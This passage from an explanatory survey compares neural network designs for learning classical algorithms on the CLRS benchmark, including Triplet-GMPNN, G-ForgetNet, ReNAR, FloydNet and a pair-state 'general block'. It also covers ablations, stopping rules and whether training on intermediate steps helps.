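Ibarz and colleagues dropped teacher forcing so that training matched testing, and made several other changes to keep training stable without it. The thirty-task average rose from 52.31% for the best 2022 baseline to 75.98%, and the average over the eight families rose from 50.84% to 74.14%. The table compares their network with the 2022 message-passing network on inputs of 64 items (80 characters for string matching).

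| Algorithm | Message-passing network, 2022 | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.89% | 99.73% |
| Jarvis' march | 34.86% | 91.01% |
| Naïve string matching | 3.92% | 78.67% |
| Insertion sort | 19.81% | 78.14% |
| Depth-first search | 6.54% | 47.79% |
| Heapsort | 10.94% | 31.04% |
| Quickselect | 1.43% | 0.47% |

The number of algorithms above 90% rose from 6 to 11. Sorting was the only family in which an older network did better, with the 2022 memory network averaging 71.53% and the new one 60.37%.

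These totals overstate what better training achieved alone, because they also reflect two changes to the processor, a gate that makes it easier for a node to keep its old state and messages that involve three nodes at a time. When Ibarz and colleagues applied their improvements to the Pointer Graph Network, its family average rose from 50.84% to 69.31%.

To separate the effects, they ran ablations, in which they removed one component and measured the score again. They report most of the results as curves and verbal descriptions, without a number for each change. Some of the evidence comes from a single processor trained on all thirty algorithms at once.

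| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| No teacher forcing | Largest effect of any change in the thirty-algorithm version. In single-algorithm training, bringing back 50% forcing clearly hurt the sorting algorithms and Kruskal's, but helped naïve string matching |
| Soft hints | Without them, sorting and naïve string matching got worse |
| Random positions | Notable gain where a network can easily overfit to positions, as in string matching; higher average in the thirty-algorithm version |
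| Unchanging hint turned into an input (eleven algorithms) | Higher average in the thirty-algorithm version |
| Special decoder for sorted orders | Higher average in the thirty-algorithm version |
| Gradient clipping | Drastically more stable learning and clearly higher validation scores in preliminary runs |
| Smaller starting weights for scalar hints | Important for stability early in training, on long traces |
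| Gate in the processor | Clearly higher average in single-algorithm training, lower scores in the thirty-algorithm version |

The single-algorithm ablation also varied the training data, with new traces, mixed sizes and different densities. The clearest evidence on fresh data is the *FloydNet* comparison described earlier.

The benefit of random positions is easiest to see in string matching. In the original training data, the pattern always began at the same position value, so a network could find it from that value alone. This shortcut fails on the longer test strings, where the pattern begins at a different value.

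Soft hints pass the decoder's predicted probabilities back into the network without rounding them to a single choice. Suppose the decoder predicts that b's parent is a with probability 0.8 and s with probability 0.2. A hard hint passes back only "a", which blocks any learning signal from later steps, because a slightly different probability would give the same "a". A soft hint passes back 0.8 and 0.2, so training can use a later error to adjust the earlier prediction. Before soft hints, only scalar hints let the signal through.

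Scalar hints caused most of the instability. They have no upper limit, their squared error grows quickly, and the network encodes them again at every step, so an error can grow from step to step even before training has begun. Smaller starting weights in the encoders of these hints reduce the growth. Gradient clipping limits the damage from any growth that remains by shrinking gradients longer than a set limit to that limit.

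The special decoder for sorting is meant to prevent answers that are not valid orders. An ordinary pointer decoder picks a predecessor for each node separately, so it can give two nodes the same one, as happened with items 2 and 3 in the earlier example with one wrong pointer. Ibarz and colleagues made the smallest item point to the largest, which closes the list into a ring where every item receives exactly one pointer, and added a separate mark for where the list begins. The decoder then applies the Sinkhorn operator to the table of scores. This operator takes the exponential of each score, then rescales the columns and rows in turn to make each add up to 1, repeating the rescaling 10 times in training and 60 times in testing. As a result, raising one node's score for a predecessor lowers the other nodes' scores for it. Some invalid orders are still possible, because two separate rings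 (1 and 2 pointing to each other, and 3, 4 and 5 in a loop of their own) also give every item exactly one pointer.

The size of each effect also depends on the order of removal. In the thirty-algorithm version, Ibarz and colleagues removed the improvements cumulatively. They started with the three-node messages, then removed random positions, the change to constant hints, the sorting decoder and soft hints, and finally brought back teacher forcing. The large drop at the end therefore comes from a network that had already lost the other five improvements. The single-algorithm tests, which removed each change on its own, also show that teacher forcing clearly hurts performance, but only on some algorithms.

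### Deciding when to stop

A user with a new problem has no true trace from which to read off the number of steps, as the benchmark's test program does. In 2019, Veličković and colleagues had already trained a network to decide for itself. After every step, a small extra network T reads the carried states of all the nodes, together with their average h̄, and produces a probability of stopping:

τ = σ( T( h₁, …, hₙ, h̄ ) )

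The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the network stops or continues depending on whether the result is above or below a threshold such as 0.5. The trace shows when the real algorithm stopped, so T can train on it with the loss for yes-or-no marks, along with all the other losses. If the network has not stopped after as many steps as the graph has nodes, the program stops it.

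They measured how often T agreed with the real Bellman-Ford algorithm at a given step, after training on graphs of 20 nodes.

| Network | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, trained with breadth-first search as well | 98.89% | 98.58% | 97.82% |
| Maximum, trained on Bellman-Ford alone | 80.18% | 91.77% | 85.22% |
| Sum, trained with breadth-first search as well | 98.09% | 88.11% | 87.71% |
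| LSTM, trained with breadth-first search as well | 83.43% | 86.74% | 83.55% |

The lower figures are weaker than they look. The right answer at most steps is to continue, so on a run of six steps a rule that never stopped would be right five times out of six, or 83%. Even at 97.82% accuracy, about one ten-step run in five would contain a wrong decision if errors were independent.

Stopping Bellman-Ford a round early can leave a wrong path, while an extra round changes nothing if the network has learned the rule exactly. If it has learned the rule imperfectly, extra rounds can introduce errors.

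### Sending gradients back through the steps

To reduce the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. The processor uses the same parameters in every round, so a parameter affects the loss at round 3 both directly, through that round's computation, and indirectly, through the states that rounds 1 and 2 produced. Backpropagation through time includes all of these effects in the gradient.

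A toy processor with one parameter w shows the effect of cutting the gradient between steps. Each step multiplies the carried state by w, starting from 1, so the state after three steps is w³. With w = 0.9, this state is 0.729 and its full gradient is 3w², or 2.43. If the training program instead treats the state after step 2 (0.81) as a fixed number, the gradient is only 0.81, the contribution of the last step. The forward calculation is unchanged, but an error at a later step no longer produces a gradient through earlier steps.

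Full backpropagation can train the network to store something at an early step that only a later step needs. But it has to keep the intermediate values of every step in memory until the end of the trace, and gradients that pass through many steps can grow very large. Dense graphs produce long traces for articulation points, bridges and Kruskal's algorithm, and these did not fit in the memory of the GPU that Ibarz and colleagues used. Cutting the gradient after each step removes the memory problem but relies on the hints, because with a loss only on the final answer, only the last step would contribute to the gradient.

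*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) compared the two methods for breadth-first search by changing one switch in the training program. In both settings, the network predicts at every step which nodes the search has reached, and the program computes a loss on that prediction. The network then rounds the prediction to yes or no and feeds it into the next step. With the switch off, the program adds up the losses and sends one gradient back through the whole run. With it on, the program computes a gradient after each step and then blocks gradients from flowing back through the state carried into the next step. Rounding already blocks the gradient through the predictions, so the update is the sum of each step's separate gradient. Both settings used the same starting parameters and order of training examples, and the choice affected how often the trained networks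 failed on deep graphs.

Ibarz and colleagues tried a middle way in their thirty-algorithm version, joining the traces end to end and cutting them into chunks of 16 steps. The carried state passes from one chunk to the next but the gradient does not. They did this to save memory and were surprised that it clearly raised the average score. Only Bellman-Ford got worse. Chunking may have helped by shifting the balance between the output loss and the hint loss, because the output loss exists only at the end of a trace and a chunk without an end trains on hints alone. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that this balance matters a great deal when one network learns many algorithms. Their experiment changed the balance and the reach of the gradient together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

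## Which network designs raised the scores?

The Pointer Graph Network scored highest in the benchmark's first tests. On 64-item inputs, it averaged 52.31% across the thirty tasks, or 50.84% across the eight algorithm families. By November 2026 the thirty-task average had reached about 97%. Part of the rise came from better training, especially using fresh examples and dropping teacher forcing, and the rest came from changes to the network itself.

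In 2022 Ibarz and colleagues built Triplet-GMPNN, a network whose messages can involve three nodes. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented G-ForgetNet, which limits what a network remembers from earlier steps. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presented ReNAR, which improved the encoder. FloydNet and the network Mohsenvand calls the general block have the two highest average scores. Both keep a vector for every ordered pair of items (a pair state), while the older designs keep one vector per item.

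| Network | Year | Average over thirty tasks | Hints in training | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer Graph Network | 2022 | 52.31% | Yes | Baseline |
| Triplet-GMPNN | 2022 | 75.98% | Yes | Three-node messages, a gate, better training |
| G-ForgetNet | 2024 | 82.89% | Yes | A gate on the state carried between steps |
| ReNAR | 2026 | 87.11% | Yes | Message passing inside the encoder, which also learns to reconstruct its input |
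| ReNAR with masking | 2026 | 88.41% | Yes | The encoder must fill in hidden hints |
| FloydNet, without hints | 2026 | 94.81% | No | Pair states, attention over every middle item |
| FloydNet, as published | 2026 | 96.64% | On 10 of 30 tasks | The same |
| Mohsenvand's general block | 2026 | 97.04% | No | Pair states, exact counts, comparison bits |

The rows come from papers with different training data, so a gap of a few points between two rows may have nothing to do with the design.

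### Messages about three nodes

The Floyd-Warshall algorithm finds the shortest path between every two nodes of a graph. It keeps a table of distances and, for one middle node k after another, checks whether going through k is shorter:

new dᵢⱼ = min( dᵢⱼ , dᵢₖ + dₖⱼ )

This rule combines values from three different pairs of nodes. In ordinary message passing, a message from j to i depends on the vectors of those two nodes and the data on their pair, so no message contains both dᵢₖ and dₖⱼ as pair data. The node vectors could supply the missing values, but node i would then have to store its distance to every other node, a list that grows with the graph while the vector stays at 128 numbers.

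Triplet-GMPNN (the letters stand for "gated message-passing neural network") adds a second kind of message for this case. For each pair i, j it computes one message per third node k and takes the maximum:

tᵢⱼₖ = T( zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ, eᵢⱼ, eᵢₖ, eₖⱼ, g )

pᵢⱼ = P( max over k of tᵢⱼₖ )

Here z, e and g are the node, pair and graph vectors from the encoding step, and T and P are small learned functions. If T produced the negated sum of dᵢₖ and dₖⱼ, the maximum would pick the shortest detour. There are n³ of these messages, so Ibarz and colleagues kept each one to eight numbers. The decoders read pᵢⱼ when they predict a value for a pair, such as a table entry. The network then discards pᵢⱼ, so information about pairs reaches the next step only through the predicted hints.

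The gate acts on the node vectors. After each step the network computes a proposed new vector for node i and a gate with entries between 0 and 1, and mixes the proposal with the old vector entry by entry:

new hᵢ = gateᵢ × proposalᵢ + (1 − gateᵢ) × old hᵢ

At the start of training, the gates are near 0.05. An old entry of 0.2 with a proposal of 1.0 then becomes 0.24, so a node changes little unless the network learns to change it more. In many algorithms, including insertion sort, nodes also change little from step to step.

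Triplet messages helped less with Floyd-Warshall than one might expect. *FloydNet* lists a score of 48.52% for Triplet-GMPNN on this algorithm in its comparison table. One plausible reason is that Triplet-GMPNN does not keep the pair vector from one step to the next.

### Limiting the carried state

In the benchmark's traces, each state and the input determine the next state. In the earlier Bellman-Ford example, the second round and the edge weights determine the third, and the first round adds no information. This is the Markov property in the title of Bohde and colleagues' paper. The 2022 networks nevertheless pass a carried state between steps along with the hints, which gives them access to their own history. A network might, for example, learn to rely on the number of steps taken. Traces are usually longer on inputs four times larger, and the history no longer resembles anything from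 training.

Bohde and colleagues' ForgetNet removes the state hᵢ that each node i carries from one step to the next. The processor now reads only xᵢ, the node's encoded input and hints, instead of the pair (xᵢ, hᵢ). Each step therefore uses only the input and the network's own latest hints.

This causes trouble early in training, when the predicted hints are still poor and later steps have no carried state to fall back on. G-ForgetNet therefore puts hᵢ back but multiplies it by a gate, and adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the gates towards zero. The network can then use its history while the hints are poor, and the penalty encourages it to stop once they improve. The gate in Triplet-GMPNN controls how much of a node's vector changes, whereas this one controls how much of the old vector the next step can read.

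G-ForgetNet averages 82.89%, almost seven points above the 75.98% that Ibarz and colleagues reported. Insertion sort rose from 78.14% to 98.40%, naïve string matching from 78.67% to 97.02%, and heapsort from 31.04% to 57.47%. Four tasks stayed below 57%: Floyd-Warshall at 56.32%, strongly connected components at 53.53%, the Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matcher at 12.45% and quickselect at 6.30%. Relying less on hidden states from earlier steps removes one source of error but doesn't give the network a new way to combine information.

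### A better encoder

Most new designs changed the processor and left the encoders as single linear functions. Huang and colleagues instead kept Triplet-GMPNN's processor and worked on the encoder. They point out that when a prediction is wrong, the usual loss cannot show whether the error came from the processor or from an encoder that passed it too little information.

ReNAR adds a second set of decoders, one per hint, which read the encoder's output before it reaches the processor and try to recover the hints that went in. The loss at each step becomes

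prediction loss + λ × reconstruction loss

with λ = 0.1. The encoder also changes. It still adds up the encoded hints of each node v into a vector zᵥ, but then it runs one layer of message passing over these vectors to get z̄ᵥ. The reconstruction decoders read z̄ᵥ, and the processor gets a gated mix of the two, so that a node's own values are not lost among those of its neighbours.

A variant sets a fixed share of the hint values to zero and counts only how well the network recovers those values. The network can do this because hints depend on one another. In depth-first search, for example, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time is still being explored, so a network that has learned this can use the two times to restore a missing mark of the node's status.

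The average score rose from 83.63% with plain Triplet-GMPNN to 87.11% with ReNAR. About four fifths of the gain came from graph algorithms. Depth-first search alone accounted for more than a third of the total gain, rising from around 60% to nearly 100%.

The reconstruction itself may matter less than the method's name suggests. With the old linear encoders, the reconstruction loss brought only marginal gains on some of the tasks. With the new encoder, Huang and colleagues varied λ from 0, which removes the reconstruction loss, to 0.2 and found that scores on the graph tasks stayed stable. Most of the improvement on those tasks therefore probably comes from the extra layer of message passing. The masked variant's 88.41% is the best result over five masking shares, and its 74.72% average on the two string tasks has a standard deviation of almost 19 points over four runs.

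Automated search has produced similar scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search*, gave a language model the code of the benchmark's reference network and had it propose edits. Each edit could change either the building blocks or how the code connects them, but not both, because changing both at once often broke the program or had effects that were hard to trace. A program then trained and scored every candidate that ran. The average score over the thirty tasks rose from 75.98% to 83.91%, compared with 80.89% for an earlier search method of the same kind. The search stayed within the starting network's family of designs. None of the designs described so far reached an average of 90%.

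### FloydNet: a vector for every pair

FloydNet maintains a vector Rᵢₖ for every ordered pair of items (i, k) across its layers, so it can store a table of distances directly, with one entry per pair.

To update Rᵢₖ, each layer combines the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible middle item j. It uses attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on how well each candidate j matches a query. In the formulas, the capital letters other than R are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors q and κ.

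- Request of the pair: qᵢₖ = Q Rᵢₖ
- Label of candidate j: κᵢⱼₖ = K₁ Rᵢⱼ + K₂ Rⱼₖ
- Content of candidate j: νᵢⱼₖ = V₁ Rᵢⱼ + V₂ Rⱼₖ
- Weight of candidate j: αᵢⱼₖ = exp(qᵢₖ · κᵢⱼₖ / √d) / Σₚ exp(qᵢₖ · κᵢₚₖ / √d)
- Result: oᵢₖ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼₖ νᵢⱼₖ

The layer does this six times in parallel with different matrices, adds the joined results to Rᵢₖ and applies a small network to each pair.

Suppose three items a, b and c have distances a–b 0.2, b–c 0.3 and a–c 0.9. Suppose also that training has found matrices that make a candidate's content the sum of its two legs, and its score that sum times −5 or −20. The network then updates the pair (a, c) as follows.

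| Middle item | Sum of the two legs | Weight, factor −5 | Weight, factor −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.107 | 0.0003 |
| b | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.9993 |
| c | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.107 | 0.0003 |
| Weighted average | | 0.585 | 0.5003 |

Floyd-Warshall would give exactly 0.5. FloydNet gets close to that if its weights are sharp enough, but keeping them sharp becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. FloydNet isn't limited to sums and minima, because it learns what to combine and how to weigh it. It also processes all middle items at once, while Floyd-Warshall takes them in order. Each layer can join two results from the previous layer, so a value after L layers can draw on up to 2ᴸ of the original pairs.

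Pair states were used before FloydNet in networks that predict protein shapes and in the Edge Transformer, which averages 80.13% in *FloydNet*'s comparison table. The Edge Transformer's attention does not combine the two legs into the label that the target pair scores. This may explain some of its gap to FloydNet, but much of FloydNet's score comes from its training data. FloydNet averages 90.13% on the benchmark's fixed dataset and 96.64% with an unlimited supply of new examples. The extra examples raised its score on the Knuth-Morris-Pratt matcher from 27.37% to 99.43% and on binary search from 75.53% to 94.47%. Quickselect did not benefit, falling from 83.70% to 80.33%, well within the spread between runs.

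FloydNet is also large. It uses 8 layers per step of the algorithm in runs with hints, because predicting hints takes a lot of memory, and 32 to 80 layers in runs without hints. With 32 layers, it has 73.3 million parameters.

### Mohsenvand's general block: counting witnesses

The general block also keeps pair states and also looks at every middle item, but half of it counts where FloydNet averages. For a pair (i, j), Mohsenvand calls each item k a candidate witness, an item that could support some fact about the pair, as a town between two others supports the fact that a route connects them. The block applies one learned yes-or-no test to the pair (i, k) and another to the pair (k, j), and counts the items that pass both:

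N(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) × B(k, j)

A(i, k) is 1 if a weighted sum of the numbers in the pair state of (i, k), plus a constant, comes out above zero, and 0 otherwise. B works in the same way with its own weights. The block computes 64 such counts for every pair, each with its own tests, and groups them in twos. It passes on none of the counts themselves. From each two counts N₁ and N₂ it passes on two bits:

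more = 1 if N₁ > N₂, otherwise 0

same = 1 if N₁ = N₂, otherwise 0

Sorting the list 5, 2, 4 shows what this can do. Suppose the pair states already record which of two items is larger. Let the tests behind N₁ admit the items k that are smaller than i and larger than j, so that N₁ counts the items between j and i. Let the tests behind N₂ admit nothing. (Here the tests are set by hand; in the real block training has to find them.)

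| Pair (i, j) | Items between j and i | N₁ | N₂ | more | same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 4) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 2) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The predecessor of an item in sorted order is the next smaller item, so 5 points to 4 and 4 points to 2. In a list of 64 items, there might be 30 items between two others. N₁ would then be 30, a number that never occurred in training, but the bits would still be 1 and 0.

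The other half of the block keeps the strength of the best witness. Here the tests return scores between 0 and 1, and the block computes

S(i, j) = max over k of ( weaker leg × stronger leg^τ )

with a learned τ between 0 and 1. A witness with leg scores 0.9 and 0.8 has strength 0.8 if τ is 0 and 0.72 if τ is 1. Like the count, the maximum does not spread out over many mediocre candidates.

A yes-or-no test is flat everywhere except at its jump, so it gives training no gradient to follow. Mohsenvand uses the exact test to compute predictions and the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to compute gradients, a known technique called straight-through estimation. The block has 146,552 parameters and reuses them in every round, whereas FloydNet has separate parameters for each layer. Including the encoder and decoders, a model for one task has under 200,000 parameters, and a 32-layer FloydNet is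 nearly 400 times as large. The block runs for 4 to 8 rounds in training and 8 in testing, uses no hints, and averages 97.04% over three runs.

To test how much the pair states contribute, Mohsenvand also replaced them with one vector per item, keeping the same way of counting and comparing. This network averaged 76.76% over the thirty tasks. The pair-state networks averaged 98.44%, though they used the better-suited of two settings for each task, and some had part of the arithmetic built in. On twelve tasks, including the four sorts, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, the two designs differed by at most half a point. On the other eighteen, the network without pair states averaged 61.31%, compared with 97.40% for those with them. Those eighteen are the tasks where the answer depends on how two things relate through a third, such as paths between all pairs, tables over stretches of a list,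 string alignment and convex hulls. The comparison rests on a single training run, but the gap is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

### What pair states cost

For n items there are n² pairs, and each pair has n possible middle items, so one round takes on the order of n³ operations per channel. That is 4,096 combinations for 16 items and 262,144 for 64, so an input four times larger requires 64 times as many. Floyd-Warshall also needs n³ additions, but only once for the whole problem. The general block does this work in each of 128 channels and eight rounds, which comes to about 270 million combinations for one 64-item input.

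The computation is manageable at this size. Mohsenvand measured 90 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor, and training one task took a median of 64 minutes on one graphics card. *FloydNet* includes a faster routine that avoids storing all n³ intermediate results. At 256 items, the ordinary version took 61.5 times as long as this routine and used 31.6 times as much memory. But the routine does not reduce the number of combinations, and *FloydNet* rules out direct use on graphs with millions of nodes. The number of three-node messages in Triplet-GMPNN also grows with the cube of the number of nodes, but each message has only eight numbers.

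### The tasks that lag

Six tasks account for about nine tenths of the general block's remaining errors. The table lists them and two tasks that used to be among the worst.

| Task | G-ForgetNet | FloydNet, as published | FloydNet, without hints | General block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 74.31% | 100.00% | 75.10% | 72.97% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 83.58% | 82.87% | 74.50% | 82.71% |
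| Maximum subarray | 78.97% | 86.20% | 80.57% | 87.86% |
| Task scheduling | 84.55% | 91.05% | 91.50% | 89.00% |
| Strongly connected components | 53.53% | 90.07% | 90.07% | 90.61% |
| Longest common subsequence | 85.43% | 95.70% | 86.10% | 95.66% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 12.45% | 99.43% | 99.43% | 99.15% |
| Quickselect | 6.30% | 80.33% | 80.33% | 99.77% |

Depth-first search visits nodes one after another, and each step depends on everything visited so far. Eight rounds are too few for that on 64 nodes. When Mohsenvand retrained the general block on 8 to 32 rounds and ran it for 64, the average rose to 86.75%, but the three runs ranged from 76.03% to 96.63%. A variant called the cold block named every parent correctly in all three runs. It passes only yes-or-no bits from one round to the next, rebuilds the rest of its state from the input each time, and learns about the nodes' positions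 only through comparisons. This resembles ForgetNet, except that the cold block finds the bits itself, without hints. FloydNet also reaches 100%, but only when it trains on hints, which give the order of the visits.

Scores on the optimal binary search tree task have barely changed since 2024. The task is to arrange keys in a search tree to minimize the expected number of comparisons, given how often each key will be looked up. The textbook algorithm fills a table over stretches of the key list, much like the one for the matrix chain task, and the pair-state design can represent that solution. When Mohsenvand wrote the table's recurrence into the network as a fixed program, the trained models were exact. Gradient descent does not find the recurrence from answers, but enumerating 219,672 small programs did, using 200 training inputs and three seconds of computing. The program it found was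 right on the entire official test. Since Mohsenvand wrote the list of candidates knowing what the answer looked like, this shows only that the training examples are enough to single out the right program from that list.

In task scheduling, every task takes one unit of time and has a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Training inputs had at most 16 tasks, so a task with a deadline of 16 always fit. The general block learned to answer "yes" when the deadline is large, a rule that fails with 64 tasks. This is why dividing the deadlines by the number of tasks, the input format change described earlier, helped so much.

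String matching scores lagged behind all others until 2026, and FloydNet's result suggests that a lack of varied training data was a large part of the reason. String matching is still hard for the cold block, which can pass on only comparisons, while the string-matching algorithms need a running count of matched characters. When the count was supplied as a fixed program, the cold block was exact in all six runs.

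For strongly connected components, the groups of nodes that can all reach one another, the answer marks each node with a representative of its group. When Mohsenvand's networks make a mistake, they usually find the right group but name the wrong representative, which they choose from the nodes where edges enter the group from outside. Small training graphs rarely contain groups with several such entry points. Adding graphs with these groups to the training set raised the cold block's score from 90.02% to 98.21%.

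Changing one component of a network can greatly improve its score on a single task. In *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Xu and Veličković (2024) replaced the maximum over a node's messages with a recurrent network that processes the messages in order. The average score, 75.78%, was no better than Triplet-GMPNN's, but the quickselect score rose from 0.47% to 87.08% and the heapsort score from 31.04% to 93.07%.

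### How far the averages can be compared

Papers report at least three average scores for Triplet-GMPNN: 75.98% in Ibarz and colleagues, 80.04% in the *FloydNet* table, and 83.63% in Huang and colleagues. A good part of the difference comes from depth-first search, where the model scored 47.79% in the original paper, around 60% in Huang and colleagues' runs, and 100% in the *FloydNet* table. Scoring may also contribute, since Huang and colleagues describe their score as an average over all hints at each step, while the benchmark scores only final answers. The averages differ by more than seven points, about as much as G-ForgetNet's entire gain. A comparison within one paper, such as ReNAR's 87.11% against 83.63% with the same processor and settings, is therefore better evidence about a design than a comparison across papers.

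Training data also differs. The original training set had 1,000 traces per task. Mohsenvand used a fixed pool of 80,000 examples at each of five sizes up to 16, and FloydNet's headline runs drew new examples without limit. Using unlimited rather than fixed data raised FloydNet's score by 6.5 points. On five graph tasks, the general block also receives a second copy of the edge weights, rescaled to the graph's typical edge weight, which the benchmark does not provide.

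FloydNet's average of 96.64% combines ten task scores from training with hints and twenty from training without them. Hints raise its depth-first search score by 24.9 points, which adds 0.83 points to the average. Mohsenvand's general block is more fairly compared with FloydNet's runs without hints, which it beats by 97.04% to 94.81%, with 13 tasks won, 7 tied and 10 lost.

The lead is only 0.40 points against the published 96.64%, and it depends largely on two tasks. The general block is 19.4 points ahead on quickselect and 27.0 points behind on depth-first search. FloydNet's three quickselect runs had a standard deviation of 8 points, which alone would move the average across tasks by 0.27 points. The gap is too small to rank the two designs.

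All these papers test on the same kind of input, and sometimes on the same inputs, so researchers can end up choosing designs because they score well on those inputs. The best-of-five masking result from Huang and colleagues is one example. Liu and colleagues' search is a stronger one, because it ranked its candidates by accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, the same measure the paper reports.

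Mohsenvand is unusually open about the problem, reporting that the general block was the last in a sequence of designs and that each earlier one had been scored on the official test inputs of the tasks it ran. The earlier 97.98% average, which uses the cold block on some tasks and the general block on others, depends on choices made after seeing results. If every choice is kept as first written down, the average is 94.77%.

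To check whether the designs had adapted to the official test inputs, Mohsenvand generated a new test file with 128 inputs per task. A single network trained on all thirty tasks scored 97.06% on the new file and 97.20% on the official one, so the designs have not adapted much to those particular inputs. Both files come from the same generator, however, so the comparison doesn't test whether the designs have adapted to the dense random graphs that generator produces.

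## Are the intermediate steps needed, or do answers suffice?

FloydNet used hints on ten of the thirty tasks in its published average, while Mohsenvand's general block trains without hints and scores slightly higher. Most earlier networks trained on hints throughout. Using hints requires somebody to design a trace for every algorithm, and the network has to run for as many steps as the trace has. Hints are worth this extra work and computation if they lead to better answers on large inputs.

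There is good reason to expect training on the intermediate steps to help. A network trained only on answers can learn any procedure that fits them, including one that works only on short lists. Training it to predict the steps as well should rule out most wrong procedures and, according to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, encourage it to learn the algorithm's rule for getting from one state to the next.

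### The 2019 comparison

In a 2019 paper, Veličković and colleagues tested whether the intermediate steps are needed. They trained versions of one message-passing network on 700 graphs of 20 nodes from seven families, such as trees, grids and random graphs. They measured how often each version predicted the correct parent for a node in the shortest-path tree.

| What the network trained on | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
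|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search | 96.84% | 93.88% | 88.79% |
| Steps of Bellman-Ford alone | 78.29% | 77.53% | 81.06% |
| Final parents only | 95.56% | 85.87% | 78.84% |

The network trained on the steps of both Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search is only about a point ahead of the answer-trained one at 20 nodes, but it leads by 8 points at 50 nodes and by 10 at 100. The evidence for hints is still mixed, because training on the steps of Bellman-Ford alone gave a much worse network than training on answers at 20 and 50 nodes, and one only 2 points better at 100, a small margin on 35 test graphs. Most of the gain came from adding the steps of breadth-first search, which may help because Bellman-Ford also has to keep track of which nodes it has reached.

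### Hint-ReLIC: hints as a guide to what a step can ignore

On the CLRS benchmark, plain hints helped even less. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) trained Triplet-GMPNN with and without hints on 17 of the 30 tasks. The version without hints scored higher on 12 of the 17 when tested on 64-item inputs. They suggest that hints matter less because the network now rereads the input at every step, which keeps it from forgetting the problem.

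Bevilacqua and colleagues kept the hints but stopped training the network to predict them. Their method uses the fact that each step of an algorithm depends on only part of the data. Bubble sort on the list 2, 1, 3 begins by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them. The first step is the same for 2, 1, 5, 3, but for 2, 5, 1, 3 the algorithm compares 2 with 5 and swaps nothing. A network that has learned the rule should therefore ignore the 5 at this step in 2, 1, 5, 3 but not in 2, 5, 1, 3.

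The method, Hint-ReLIC, trains for this directly. For each training input, it picks a random step and builds a larger input on which the algorithm does the same thing up to that step. For bubble sort, it can add items to the end of the list. For depth-first search, which in the benchmark visits neighbours with smaller positions first, it can add nodes with large positions.

Suppose that depth-first search is about to record node 2 as the parent of node 4. The network computes a vector for every candidate parent of node 4. Let a be the vector for candidate 2 in the original graph, and bᵤ the vector for candidate u in the enlarged graph. The main part of the loss is

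−ln [ exp(φ(a, b₂)) / Σ exp(φ(a, bᵤ)) ], with the sum over all candidates u other than 2

where φ is a learned measure of similarity. The loss falls when a resembles b₂ and rises when a resembles the vector of any other candidate. The trace supplies the information that 2 is the right parent, so the method still depends on hints. The enlarged inputs have at most one item more than the largest training input, so the network never trains on anything close to the test size.

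Heapsort rose from 32.12% with plain hints to 95.16%, strongly connected components from 38.53% to 76.79%, and Floyd-Warshall from 46.51% to 72.23%. Part of the gain on some tasks comes from a simpler change. Bevilacqua and colleagues add a reverse hint for every pointer, so each node also has a record of which nodes point to it. Adding reverse pointers to plain hints raised heapsort to 49.13% but lowered strongly connected components to 31.40%.

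Reverse pointers also explain the disagreement about Triplet-GMPNN's score on depth-first search. According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, reverse pointers allowed Bevilacqua and colleagues to reach 100% on that task. The comparison table in *FloydNet* also lists Triplet-GMPNN at 100%, and its entries for heapsort and insertion sort are identical to the scores Bevilacqua and colleagues obtained with reverse pointers.

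### Training on answers alone

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, argue that hints can force a network into a procedure that suits it badly, because a graph network updates all its nodes at once, while most textbook algorithms change one or two things at a time. They trained one network on insertion sort with hints and another without. On lists of 64 items, the network without hints had predicted nearly all its final pointers after the first few steps. The one with hints worked partly in sequence, and the pointers it predicted as hints often disagreed with its own final answer, which suggests that it treated the hints as a separate task. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) reports a similar shortcut in the benchmark's hint-trained baseline for insertion sort, whose internal states often contain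 the finished order before the trace ends.

A hint-trained network decodes its predicted hints at each step and encodes them again for the next, so removing the hint loss also removes this part of the network. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept the loop but didn't train it towards any target, so the network could learn what to pass through it. They also dropped the position feature on tasks where the answer doesn't depend on it, and set the number of steps in proportion to the input size. With these changes, Triplet-GMPNN beat the plain hint-trained version on 14 of 18 tasks.

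Some tasks also used a second loss. Any sorting algorithm that only compares items takes the same steps on 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 as on 90, 20, 70, 30, 10, because the items are in the same relative order. The second loss pushes the network towards similar states on two such lists at every step. It relies on the fact that only the order matters, but doesn't favour any particular sorting algorithm. With it, the sorting score rose from 90.67% to 98.74%.

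The table shows 64-item scores for four ways of training the same processor. The third column includes the extra loss on the tasks where Rodionov and Prokhorenkova applied it.

| Task | Plain hints | No hints | No hints, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.12% | 68.50% | 98.74% | 95.16% |
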